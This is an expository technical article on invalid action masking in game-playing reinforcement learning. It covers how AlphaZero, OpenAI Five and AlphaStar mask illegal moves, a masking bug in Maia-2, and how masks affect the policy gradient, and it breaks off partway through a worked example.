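# Invalid action masking in game-playing reinforcement learning, and what the agent learns about illegal moves

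## Legal moves, policy networks and what a mask does

Invalid action masking is a reinforcement learning technique that stops a program from choosing actions its task does not allow. In a game, an action is invalid if the rules or the current state of the game do not allow it, and in board games such an action is usually called an illegal move. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial. It acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase those rewards. To apply masking, the game's code supplies an action mask, a list with one yes-or-no entry per action, and the program gives every action marked "no" a probability of zero before it picks one. Masking is routine in game playing. It is used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go; OpenAI Five, which plays the team battle game Dota 2; and AlphaStar, DeepMind's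 program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

### A fixed list of outputs, a changing set of moves

Masks are needed because a neural network's last layer has a fixed number of output units, each standing for the same action in every state, while the set of valid actions keeps changing. One state might have five valid actions and another seven (Huang and Ontañón, 2020, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*). Designers therefore pool the actions of all states into one list, much of which is invalid at any moment. For Dota 2, the list has 1,837,080 entries. One of them might be buying an item, which is valid only while the player has enough gold.

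In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero's chess network an 8 × 8 × 73 block of move outputs. The 8 × 8 part gives the square a piece moves from, and the 73 part gives the type of move: 56 straight or diagonal moves (seven distances in eight directions), eight knight moves, and nine underpromotions, where a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes a knight, bishop or rook. The network therefore has 4,672 outputs, and it scores all of them in every position, including those that are illegal there. For example, White's common first move, the pawn from e2 to e4, is the output "from e2, two squares north", which still gets a score when e2 is empty.

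Very few of the 4,672 outputs are legal in any one position. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, used averages from master games to put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30. Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, found that the number starts at 20, climbs to about 40 over some 20 moves and then falls; in games between AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish, the average was about 25. With 30 legal moves, 0.64% of the outputs are legal, so a network that chose uniformly at random from all its outputs would pick an illegal move more than 99% of the time.

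Of the 4,672 outputs in the list, 2,814 are never legal, because they lead off the board or underpromote a pawn from the wrong rank. The other 1,858 are each legal in some position. They comprise 1,456 queen moves and 336 knight moves, summed over the 64 squares of an empty board, and 66 underpromotions, three for each of the 22 ways a pawn can step or capture onto the last rank. A network could learn to score the 2,814 low without considering the position, so only its scores for the 1,858 can show whether it tells legal moves from illegal ones.

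### From a state to a choice

A state is everything in the current situation that affects what can happen next. Besides where the pieces stand, Shannon's definition of a chess position includes whether the king and rooks have moved, which affects whether castling is legal, and the last move, which affects whether a pawn may capture *en passant*. AlphaZero's input likewise includes castling rights and a history of eight positions. The network therefore receives the facts that determine which moves are legal, but this doesn't show whether it works out legality from them.

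At turn $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ from the full list $\mathcal{A}$. The game then pays a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state, possibly with some chance involved:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad a_t \in \mathcal{A}.$$

The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state; $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers, or parameters, of the network. The network first computes a raw score for each action, the logit. In the usual design this is

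$$l_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the activity of the last hidden layer and $w_a$ is a set of weights belonging to action $a$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(l_a(s))}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \exp(l_b(s))}.$$

Because of the division, no logit matters on its own. Raising one action's probability lowers the others'.

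*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the simplest version of this policy, a table with a separate score for every state-action pair. Updating the scores in one state doesn't change those in any other. A network has far too few parameters to store a separate score for every pair. It uses the same weights in every state, so what it learns about a move in one position carries over to positions it has never encountered, which can help or hurt.

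The remaining terms concern learning. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

In a board game where the only reward is the result and nothing is discounted, the return is simply the result. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines two averages of it: $V_\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference,

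$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the advantages in a state add up to zero.

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so as to raise the expected return $J$. Huang and Ontañón write the standard estimate as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right].$$

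The agent plays some games, then shifts probability towards the actions that came before high returns. Most algorithms replace $G_t$ with an estimate of the advantage, which leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and, as Murphy explains, makes the gradient estimate less noisy. An action with a negative advantage then loses probability when the agent tries it. AlphaZero instead fits its policy to the results of a search over future moves.

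A mask enters between the logits and the choice. Write $m(s,a) = 1$ if action $a$ is valid in state $s$ and 0 if it is invalid. The masked policy is

$$\pi^{m}_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\exp(l_a(s))}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} m(s,b)\exp(l_b(s))},$$

and the plain softmax over all actions is the unmasked policy. The total probability that the unmasked policy puts on valid actions is the valid mass, $v(s) = \sum_{b} m(s,b)\,\pi_\theta(b \mid s)$. Dividing each valid action's unmasked probability by $v(s)$ gives exactly the masked policy. Huang and Ontañón use an example with four actions and equal logits, so that each has probability 0.25. With the third action invalid, the valid mass is 0.75 and the mask leaves the other three with a third each. What the same operation does to the gradient is a subject of its own.

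### Invalid moves and bad moves

A move's legality is separate from its quality. In chess, a move that lets the opponent take the queen for nothing is legal but terrible, while moving a bishop like a knight is illegal, so its quality is irrelevant. Shannon made this distinction when he called a machine that merely plays legal chess trivial and described choosing a legal move at random as an "extremely poor" strategy. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for learning agents. An agent has to learn from experience which valid actions are poor, but the game's code can determine exactly which actions are valid from the state.

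Papers differ slightly in what they count as a valid action. Zabounidis and colleagues require that an action's preconditions hold and that it is safe, so walking into lava is invalid even if the game permits it. Huang and Ontañón go by the game's rules alone, so they would count walking into lava as a valid but bad action. A mask that also rules out unsafe actions gives the agent some strategy along with the rules.

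The distinction between illegal moves and bad legal moves is easy to lose in a policy network, because the network can only mark a move as undesirable by giving it a low probability. If an illegal move and a legal blunder both have a probability of one in ten thousand, the output doesn't show which one is illegal.

### Three ways of handling invalid actions

The designer can use a mask to exclude invalid actions, so that the game never receives one. This requires code that works out which actions are valid at every step, and the mask must cover every part of an action to exclude all invalid ones. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments with µRTS, a small real-time strategy game for research, the mask covered only two parts of a command, which unit to command and which unit to attack, so the masked agent could still issue some invalid commands.

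A second way is to let the agent attempt any action and add a negative reward, called the invalid action penalty, whenever the action is invalid, in the hope that the agent will learn to stop. The designer chooses the size of the penalty; Huang and Ontañón tried −0.01, −0.1 and −1.

They also tried a penalty of zero, which amounts to the third way, in which the game discards the invalid action and the agent wastes a turn. Nothing marks the attempt as wrong. The agent loses only a step, out of at most 200 per episode in their set-up.

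A complete mask stops invalid actions from reaching the game. Without one, the game's response to an invalid action matters a great deal, both in training and in any test that removes the mask. The game may leave the state unchanged and let the agent try again, pass the turn to the opponent, let the clock run on, or end the game and score it as a loss. The table shows how each response would affect an agent that samples from its unmasked policy with a valid mass of 0.99 in every state.

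| Response to an invalid attempt | What follows | Cost at a valid mass of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Same state, and the agent tries again | About 1.01 attempts per move |
| Lost turn | The opponent moves, or time passes | 1 turn in 100 |
| Forfeit | The game ends as a loss | About 1 game in 3, over 40 moves |

The same network thus looks nearly perfect or badly broken depending on a detail of the game's code. The way the agent picks its action also matters. Suppose an invalid action has no effect. If an agent without memory always takes its highest-scoring action, and that action is invalid, it will repeat the action for as long as the game allows, because the state, and therefore every score, stays the same. An agent that samples its actions will eventually pick a valid one.

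How a game responds to an illegal move can change which action is best. Zabounidis and colleagues hold that an invalid action is always worse than some valid one, whether the game ignores it, penalises it or blocks it. That is plausible for the exploration games they study, but it would fail in chess if an illegal attempt simply forfeited the turn, because the attempt would then work as a pass. Passing would be the best option in zugzwang, a position in which every legal move does harm. Shannon noted that a right to pass would provably guarantee White at least a draw. An agent trained under such a rule could benefit from attempting illegal moves on purpose, so the number of attempts would be a poor measure of what it had learned about the rules.

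### Four things "knowing" could mean

An agent with a complete mask never makes an illegal move, but this alone does not show whether it knows which moves are illegal, because the masked policy does not depend on the logits of invalid actions. In the earlier four-action example, with the third action invalid, one network might give each action an unmasked probability of 0.25, while another gives them 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 and 0.01. After masking, both networks choose each of the three valid actions with a probability of one third, so records of their play cannot distinguish them.

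To find a difference one has to look behind the mask, and there "knows which moves are illegal" could mean at least four things:

1. The agent avoids illegal moves when nobody supplies the mask.
2. Its unmasked policy gives illegal moves a low probability, so that the valid mass is close to 1.
3. Someone who examines the network's internal activations can read from them which moves are legal.
4. The network uses that information when it chooses.

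An agent can put most of its probability on illegal moves and still play legally if it always takes the top-scoring move. Suppose a chess network puts 4% of its probability on one good legal move and spreads the other 96% evenly over the remaining 4,671 outputs. Each of those gets about 0.02%, so the top-scoring move is legal. If the agent samples instead, it attempts an illegal move about 95 times in 100. A result about play without the mask therefore means little unless we know how the agent selected its moves.

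The second sense also has a difficulty, because illegal moves are similar to bad ones. A network might score an illegal move low because something in it represents the move as forbidden by the rules, or because the move resembles others that lost games, and the valid mass is the same in both cases.

For the third sense, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict which moves are legal from the network's activations. A probe can succeed even when the unmasked policy does badly, since a network may carry information that its output layer doesn't use. A probe can also succeed when the network hasn't learned legality. Legality follows from the board, which is the network's input, so a powerful enough classifier could learn the rules itself from any layer that preserves the position.

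The fourth sense is the most demanding because it is a causal claim. Testing it would require altering the part of the activations that encodes whether a move is legal, then checking whether the unmasked policy's preferences change to match. A masked agent could encode this information without using it to rule out moves, since the mask already does that.

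## How AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar apply their masks

What a network can learn about illegal moves depends on how its mask works, but Huang and Ontañón noted that earlier papers treated masking as an auxiliary detail and usually gave it only a few sentences. For each of the three systems, it matters what computes the mask, whether the mask rules out every invalid action, and whether the network also receives the list of available actions as an input. A network that receives this list can tell which actions are valid without learning any rules.

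### Computing the masked probabilities

A softmax gives every action with a finite logit a nonzero probability, so the program has to suppress invalid actions separately. In the usual procedure, as Huang and Ontañón describe it, the program replaces the logits of invalid actions with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, and leaves the other logits unchanged. It then applies the softmax and samples an action from the result.

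Suppose four actions have logits of 2, 1, 3 and −1, and the third is invalid. Without masking, the invalid action is the most likely, with a probability of 0.66. The program masks it by replacing its logit with −100,000,000. The exponential of any number below about −104 is so small that a computer working with standard 32-bit numbers stores it as zero, so the invalid action gets a probability of zero. The exponentials of the other three logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the valid actions get probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

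The replacement value has to be far below the other logits because there can be many invalid actions. If a chess program used −10 in a position where the 30 legal moves all had a logit of 0, each of the 4,642 illegal outputs would get a tiny probability, but together they would get 0.7%, or about one illegal attempt in 143 moves.

Some programs use minus infinity instead. The choice matters only when the mask rules out every action, which can happen because of a bug or because the game is already over. With minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and returns "not a number", an error that quickly spreads through the network's parameters and is easy to notice. If every logit is −100,000,000, the softmax returns a uniform distribution over invalid actions and the program keeps running without an error.

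### The multiplication error

Multiplying the logits by a mask of ones and zeros doesn't rule out invalid actions. It sets their logits to zero, but the softmax exponentiates the logits, and exp(0) = 1, so each invalid action keeps a nonzero probability. The table shows this error for the four actions above.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
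| Correct mask | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Logits multiplied by the mask | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| The same, with every logit first lowered by 5 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.934 | 0.002 |

In the third row, the invalid action is more likely than the valid fourth action. The error is worse in the last row, where every logit is lower by the same amount. That shift has no effect on a softmax, so the unmasked policy and the result of a correct mask are both unchanged. But the faulty mask raises the invalid action's logit from −2 to 0 while the valid ones stay below zero, which gives the invalid action 93% of the probability. The harm from this error therefore depends on the overall level of the logits, which normally doesn't affect the policy.

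This error appeared in the code of *Maia-2*, a chess network from the University of Toronto's CSSLab that predicts the moves of human players of different strengths. The program multiplied the logits by the legal-move mask before the softmax. A GitHub user, mcognetta, reported the error in a pull request, and the proposed fix was to add minus infinity to the logit of each illegal move. A convenient way to do this is to add the logarithm of the mask, since log 1 = 0 and log 0 is minus infinity.

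In one position from the discussion of the fix, the 22 legal moves had a combined probability of 0.949, so about 5% had gone to illegal moves. This error is easy to overlook because the faulty mask gives every illegal move the same logit, which spreads the 5% evenly over a long list, and no single illegal move stands out. The legal moves also keep their order, because their probabilities all shrink by the same factor. A program that only played the top move would therefore have behaved normally in this position, but Maia-2 is meant to estimate how often people choose each move, and its estimates for the legal moves were all about 5% too low.

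### AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's mask in one sentence, writing that the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. As they describe it, the mask comes after the softmax, whereas the procedure above applies it before. The two orders give the same masked policy mathematically but can differ on a computer. Unless the logits are masked first, all the legal probabilities round to zero when an illegal move's logit exceeds every legal one by more than about 104, which leaves nothing to rescale.

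The mask comes from code that contains the complete rules of the game. AlphaZero also needs this code to choose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game before each move. During training, it ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that have a high probability according to the network, a high estimated value and few earlier visits. The rules code works out the position after each move and detects when the game has ended. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and outputs probabilities for the next move. AlphaZero therefore has to mask illegal moves in the positions it searches as well as in the one on the board. In matches, it searched about 80,000 chess positions a second.

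The network's probabilities only guide the search. In training, AlphaZero picks a move with probability proportional to the number of visits it received, and in matches it plays the most visited one. An illegal move can't be played if the search never visits it, but giving the move a probability of zero doesn't guarantee that. The search, inherited from AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, adds a bonus for rarely visited moves to each move's estimated value, and scales the bonus by the move's probability. An illegal move with zero probability would get no bonus, but if the program gave unvisited moves a default value of 0, the illegal move would still outrank the legal ones in a losing position, where their values are all negative. It is safer to leave illegal moves out of the search tree.

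Exploration noise creates a similar risk. Silver and colleagues mix random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search so that AlphaZero tries unusual moves, and they set the noise's shape according to the typical number of legal moves in each game. If a program spread that noise over all 4,672 outputs after masking, illegal moves would get some probability back.

AlphaZero's mask excludes every illegal move, because each output of the network stands for an entire move and the mask has a yes-or-no entry for each output. The same is true of the shogi network, which has 11,259 outputs, and the Go network, which has 362, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for a pass.

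AlphaZero's chess network doesn't receive a list of legal moves. Its input is 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. Of these, 112 encode an eight-position history, including repetition counts. The other seven give the player's colour, the total move count, the number of moves without progress, and castling for each side of the board and each player. Silver and colleagues describe the castling planes as giving the "legality" of castling. Since these planes cover both players, not only the one about to move, they most likely record whether a player still has the right to castle, rather than whether castling is possible now. A king in check, for instance, may keep the right but can't use it yet. The network has to compute anything else it represents about legality from the positions of the pieces.

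AlphaZero's search can rely on the rules at every step, but the training loss determines what happens to the network's raw scores for illegal moves. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches with a learned model instead of the rules code, so it can look up the legal moves only for the position on the board.

### OpenAI Five

Actions in Dota 2 have several parts, and OpenAI Five's mask covers only some of them. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) splits each action into a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, and three parameters: a short delay with four possible values, a target chosen from 189 units, and a position on a 9 × 9 grid around a unit. With at most 30 primary actions, this gives the 1,837,080 combinations mentioned earlier (30 × 4 × 189 × 81).

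This figure overstates the number of distinct actions, because most primary actions ignore some of the parameters. A move uses the delay and the grid position, which makes 324 combinations, and an attack uses the delay and the target unit, which makes 756. A spell aimed at a point near a chosen unit uses all three, which makes 61,236. Berner and colleagues counted the available actions in the two games against the world champions, Team OG, and found that the average ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the hero (the character a player controls). Spells that use all three parameters probably account for much of that variation.

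OpenAI's researchers wrote "action filters" for many of the primary actions. These filters are short pieces of code that decide whether an action is currently available. They check, for example, whether a valid target is nearby and whether a spell or item is on cooldown (still recharging after its last use). The network chooses only from the remaining primary actions, which averaged 8.1 in the games against OG.

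The filters don't restrict the choice of target. Even when a hero can attack because an enemy is close, the network may pick another unit from the list, which includes allies and buildings. The game then treats the action as a no-op, so the hero does nothing. The reward includes no specific penalty for this mistake, and because "do nothing" is also a primary action, picking an invalid target has the same effect as choosing that action.

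Such a mistake does little harm because OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times a second and makes about 20,000 decisions in a game. If 10 of the 189 units were valid targets, an untrained network picking at random would need about 19 attempts to hit one, or two and a half seconds. That may be why the designers could leave the mask incomplete. In a turn-based game where a failed attempt uses up a move, 18 wasted turns would usually lose the game.

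Unlike a chess move generator, which is normally correct, a hand-written filter can also allow unavailable actions or block available ones. The agent can learn from trying an unavailable action, which wastes a fraction of a second, but it can't learn that a blocked action is useful because it never gets to try it. For example, a rule that requires a nearby target could prevent a hero from casting a spell where an enemy is about to arrive.

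OpenAI also used scripts, instead of the network, to decide which items a hero buys, in what order it improves its abilities and what the courier, a unit that carries items, does. Berner and colleagues use the word "mask" for a training step as well, which leaves out any action parameters that the chosen action does not use, because their gradients would be pure noise. This step does not affect which actions the agent can choose.

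The list of available actions enters the network in an unusual place. In a network diagram from OpenAI (2018), each available action has an embedding, a learned vector of numbers that stands for it. The network's main part is an LSTM, a type of network with a memory that carries over from one step to the next. The program takes the dot product of an output vector computed from the LSTM, here called $q(s)$, with the embedding $e_a$ of each available action, and applies the softmax to the results:

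$$\pi^m_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(q(s)^\top e_a)}{\sum_{b \text{ available}} \exp(q(s)^\top e_b)}.$$

Giving the network only the embeddings of available actions produces the same probabilities as the usual mask, but the network never computes logits for unavailable actions. To find the unmasked policy, a researcher would have to give the network the embeddings of those actions too.

The list of available actions is applied after the LSTM has run, so the LSTM doesn't receive it as input. The list would add little, though, because the LSTM's roughly 16,000 inputs already include the cooldown of every visible item and ability and a flag for whether each ability is "castable". For spells, this flag gives nearly the same information as the filter.

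### AlphaStar

AlphaStar's mask is harder to establish. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, explains how the agent builds up its actions but does not describe a mask. The network details are in a supplementary file.

An AlphaStar action consists of an action type, one of several hundred, together with the units that should carry it out, a target, and settings such as how long to wait before the next observation. This makes about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, far too many for one list of outputs. The network therefore chooses the parts one after another, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones:

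$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Every factor in this product is a separate set of probabilities, so a designer can mask some of them and leave others alone.

Earlier StarCraft II agents usually masked only the action type. They learned in the StarCraft II Learning Environment, which DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, introduced as a research challenge in *StarCraft II* (2017). According to *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents in this environment often set the probability of unavailable action types to zero. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) adds that PySC2, the environment's Python interface, supplies no mask for the rest of the action. An agent can choose a building that it is able to build but try to place it where there is no room. The game rejects such a command, as it would from a human player.

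AlphaStar may well have masked its action types too, but the earlier practice doesn't prove it, because AlphaStar used a different, "raw" interface to the game. In their list of earlier work that used masking, Huang and Ontañón cite the 2017 environment paper for StarCraft II, not the AlphaStar paper. The only filter that Vinyals and colleagues describe is a layer between the agent and the game that limits the agent to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. Its purpose is to keep the agent from winning by acting faster than a human, and it is unrelated to whether actions are valid.

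The observations listed in the AlphaStar paper don't include the available actions, but they do include much of what determines them, such as the player's resources, the progress of each building and the attack cooldown of each unit. One map layer marks where the player can build, which is nearly a mask for placing buildings. The program could also have derived a list of available actions from these observations before passing them on. According to Yekun's (2019) notes on the detailed architecture, the part of the network that chooses the action type receives the output of the LSTM and, separately, a selection of numerical features called the scalar context. Those features could give it such a list directly, but the AlphaStar paper doesn't specify whether they include one.

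Before AlphaStar began reinforcement learning, Vinyals and colleagues trained it to imitate human players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they penalised it for drifting away from this imitation. Experienced players mostly give commands that the game can carry out, so imitation probably pushed the network towards valid actions with or without a mask. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five had no human examples to imitate.

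### Masks that cover part of an action

When an action has several parts, a separate mask for each part may not be enough. Suppose a unit can attack enemies or heal friends. Both verbs and both kinds of target are valid, so two independent masks would also allow healing an enemy and attacking a friend. To rule those out, the program has to compute the target mask after the agent has chosen the verb. It also has to mask any verb that has no valid target, because an agent that chose "heal" with nobody to heal would find every target masked. OpenAI's check for a valid target nearby does this.

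*Gym-μRTS* describes a training environment, built on the strategy game µRTS, that masks actions in two steps. The agent first chooses a unit, using a mask with one entry per square of the map. The program then gets a second mask from the game, with 78 entries that mark which action types and parameters that unit can use.

A partial mask, which covers only the action type, probably helps more in games with many action types. In the *Gym-μRTS* experiments, such a mask made little difference, while a full mask improved performance considerably. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, masking unavailable actions was crucial for learning on one of the StarCraft II mini-games. µRTS has six action types, so a mask on them can remove at most five options, while StarCraft II has hundreds, most of which are unavailable at any moment.

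A partial mask therefore helps most on the part of the action with the largest share of invalid options. Huang and Ontañón's partial mask fits this pattern. It covers the choices of unit and target, which have more options on larger maps and 576 each on a 24 × 24 map. Usually only two of the 576 squares hold a unit that the agent can command. The parts they left unmasked have four to seven options each, so an agent can find a valid combination by trial and error.

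Partial masks are still in use. *Two-Bridge* (2026) presents a StarCraft II benchmark in which a group of Marines (soldiers) has to navigate and fight. The agent chooses an action type (do nothing, move or attack), which Marines will carry it out, and a direction or an enemy. The mask applies only to the action type. It allows moving only if a Marine is alive, and attacking only if an enemy is present. Both conditions hold for most of a battle, so the mask rarely rules anything out. The agent could also easily infer the mask from its observations, which include information about each unit and the number of enemies left.

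### The mask as an input

The table compares the four systems.

| System | Who computes the mask | Is it complete? | Is the list of available actions an input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules code that the search also uses | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Five | Filters written by OpenAI's researchers | No, invalid targets remain possible | Only at the output, but the main network receives cooldowns and "castable" flags |
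| AlphaStar | The paper doesn't specify | The paper doesn't specify | Not among the listed observations, but the program could derive it from them |
| *Two-Bridge* agent | The training code | No, it covers only the verb | No, but the observations make it easy to infer |

Of these systems, AlphaZero is the cleanest test of whether a masked network learns the rules, because its input doesn't mark which knight moves are legal. If a probe can decode those moves from a hidden layer, either the network or the probe must have derived them from the board. OpenAI Five receives a "castable" flag as input, so a probe that detects which spells are available may only be picking up a flag the network passed along.

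It is still useful to give a network information about which actions are available, because availability affects strategy as well as validity. A hero whose best spell is recharging may need to retreat, and the network can make that decision only if it receives the cooldown. OpenAI Five gets the same data about visible enemy heroes, whose actions it never chooses. So a network may rely heavily on its availability inputs without ever using them to lower the score of an invalid action.

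Software libraries make it easy to feed the mask to the network by accident. MaskablePPO, an algorithm in the widely used reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, gets a mask from the game at every step, stores it, and applies it again when recomputing the probabilities during training. The mask stays separate from the observation unless the programmer combines them. PettingZoo, a library of multi-player games, returns the observation and mask together in a dictionary for its board and card games. The programmer is supposed to send the observation to the network and apply the mask to the logits. If the code flattens the whole dictionary into one vector instead, the agent will still train and play legally, but its network will receive the mask as input, so a probe for legal moves will succeed at the first layer.

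## What a mask does to the policy gradient

A mask affects training as well as play, because the gradient depends on which set of probabilities the program differentiates. Huang and Ontañón demonstrate this with the four-action example from earlier, set up as a game that ends after one action and always gives a reward of 1. The policy's only parameters are the four logits, all equal to 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25.

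### The four-action example

For a softmax policy, the effect of logit $l_b$ on the log-probability of action $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial l_b} = \mathbf{1}[a = b] - \pi_\theta(b \mid s),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a = b]$ is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent samples the first action and gets its return of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is

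$$[0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25],$$

so the update raises the first logit and lowers the other three equally.

Now suppose the third action is invalid and the program masks it, which leaves the others with a third each. The gradient for the same choice and return is then

$$[0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33].$$

The third entry is zero because the program has overwritten the third logit, so changing that logit would change nothing. Huang and Ontañón conclude that masking does more than rescale the probabilities, since it also takes the invalid action's logit out of the update. (Their general formula for the gradient has a wrong index in one exponential, which makes no difference here because the logits are equal.)

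Both gradients come from a single sampled action. Every action in this game earns 1, so the agent has nothing to learn, and both gradients average to zero over many samples. The example shows which logits an update can change.

Multiplying invalid logits by zero, the error described earlier, also gives them a zero gradient, because the product is zero whatever the logit is. A program with that error can choose an invalid action but can't lower that action's logit in response.

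### Proposition 1

Huang and Ontañón prove in Proposition 1 that the masked gradient is the true policy gradient of the masked policy. In any given state, the mask applies either the identity function to a logit, leaving it unchanged, or a constant function, replacing it with −100,000,000. Both functions and the softmax that follows are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are differentiable with respect to the parameters $\theta$. The policy gradient theorem, which gives the formula for $\nabla_\theta J$, assumes that a policy is differentiable in its parameters, so it applies to the masked policy.

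The mask changes abruptly from one state to the next, but this does no harm because training differentiates with respect to $\theta$, not the state. This argument requires the mask to be independent of $\theta$. A mask from the game's code meets this condition, but one that the network predicts might not.

Another way to see the result is to treat the game as having a different set of actions in each state. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, note that once the mask is known, learning the rest of the game is statistically the same as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They also credit Huang and Ontañón with showing that masking "preserves the convergence" of policy gradient methods, but the proposition proves only that the update points in the right direction. Whether training converges, and to what, also depends on the step size, the network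 and how well the agent explores.

The proposition implies nothing about the unmasked policy. In a state where an action is invalid, the action's logit affects neither the masked policy nor its expected return, so training in that state does not favor any particular value for the logit.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, make a similar point about shields, which stop an agent from taking unsafe actions. Their shielded policy is the network's own policy conditioned on the action being safe. If safety is a yes-or-no matter, this is the same formula as a mask. They warn that training aims to make only the shielded policy optimal, so the network's own policy is unlikely to match the one it would have learned without a shield.

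### The valid-mass identity

The unmasked probability of a valid action is its masked probability times the valid mass. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \log \pi^m_\theta(a \mid s) + \log v(s) \qquad \text{for valid } a,$$

and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi^m_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta \log v(s).$$

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) derives this identity for continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies, with an integral over the allowed region in place of $v(s)$. For a list of actions, the identity follows from the definition of the masked policy alone.

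In the four-action example, subtracting the masked gradient from the unmasked one leaves

$$[0.083,\ 0.083,\ -0.25,\ 0.083].$$

This should be the gradient of the log valid mass, which can also be computed directly:

$$\frac{\partial \log v(s)}{\partial l_b} = \pi^m_\theta(b \mid s) - \pi_\theta(b \mid s).$$

This is 1/3 − 1/4 = 0.083 for each valid action and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for the invalid one, so the two results agree.

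When the agent takes a valid action, only the valid-mass term of the update changes the logits of invalid actions, and a standard mask removes that term. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and equal logits, the term would raise each legal move's logit by 0.033 and lower each of the 4,642 illegal ones by 0.0002, for a return of 1 and a learning rate of 1. The total decrease across the illegal logits equals the combined probability of the illegal moves, so it shrinks as the valid mass approaches 1.

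The term doesn't always favour valid actions, because the update multiplies it by the return or the advantage. If a valid action has a negative advantage, the term lowers the valid mass. To see when unmasked training teaches validity overall, consider a game with one decision. Let $R_{\text{valid}}$ be the average return when the agent picks a valid action and $R_{\text{invalid}}$ the average when it picks an invalid one. The expected return is then $J = v R_{\text{valid}} + (1 - v) R_{\text{invalid}}$, and its gradient is

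$$\nabla J = v \nabla R_{\text{valid}} + (1 - v) \nabla R_{\text{invalid}} + (R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{invalid}}) \nabla v.$$

The first two terms concern choices among valid actions and among invalid ones, respectively. The agent learns validity from the last term, which raises the valid mass whenever valid actions earn more on average than invalid ones. In Huang and Ontañón's example, all four actions earn 1, so this term is zero. If the invalid action earned 0 instead, the expected return would equal the valid mass, and the whole gradient would be [0.0625, 0.0625, −0.1875, 0.0625]. With a mask, the expected return is $R_{\text{valid}}$, so the last term is missing no matter how low a return an invalid action would have earned.

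A program can apply a mask and still keep the valid-mass term in its gradient. In one of their methods, Stolz and colleagues couldn't compute the gradient of the policy's integral over the valid actions, so they treated it as a constant and used the gradient of the unmasked policy. Naive masking uses the same gradient for discrete actions.

### Logits that move without being trained

If the policy were a table of separate logits, an invalid action's logit would keep its initial value, and the logits of valid actions could fall below it. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) point out in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* that a valid action with a negative advantage loses probability while an invalid one receives no gradient, so the valid actions "are punished more than invalid actions".

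Because states share weights in a network, training in states where an action is valid also moves its logit in states where it is invalid. A small invented example shows how large this effect can be. It has three actions and two states, A and B, with logits $l_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$ as before. The features are $\phi(A) = (1, 0)$ and $\phi(B) = (0.8, 0.6)$. Their dot product is 0.8, so when training in one state moves an action's logit there by 1, the same action's logit in the other state moves by 0.8. All the weights start at zero.

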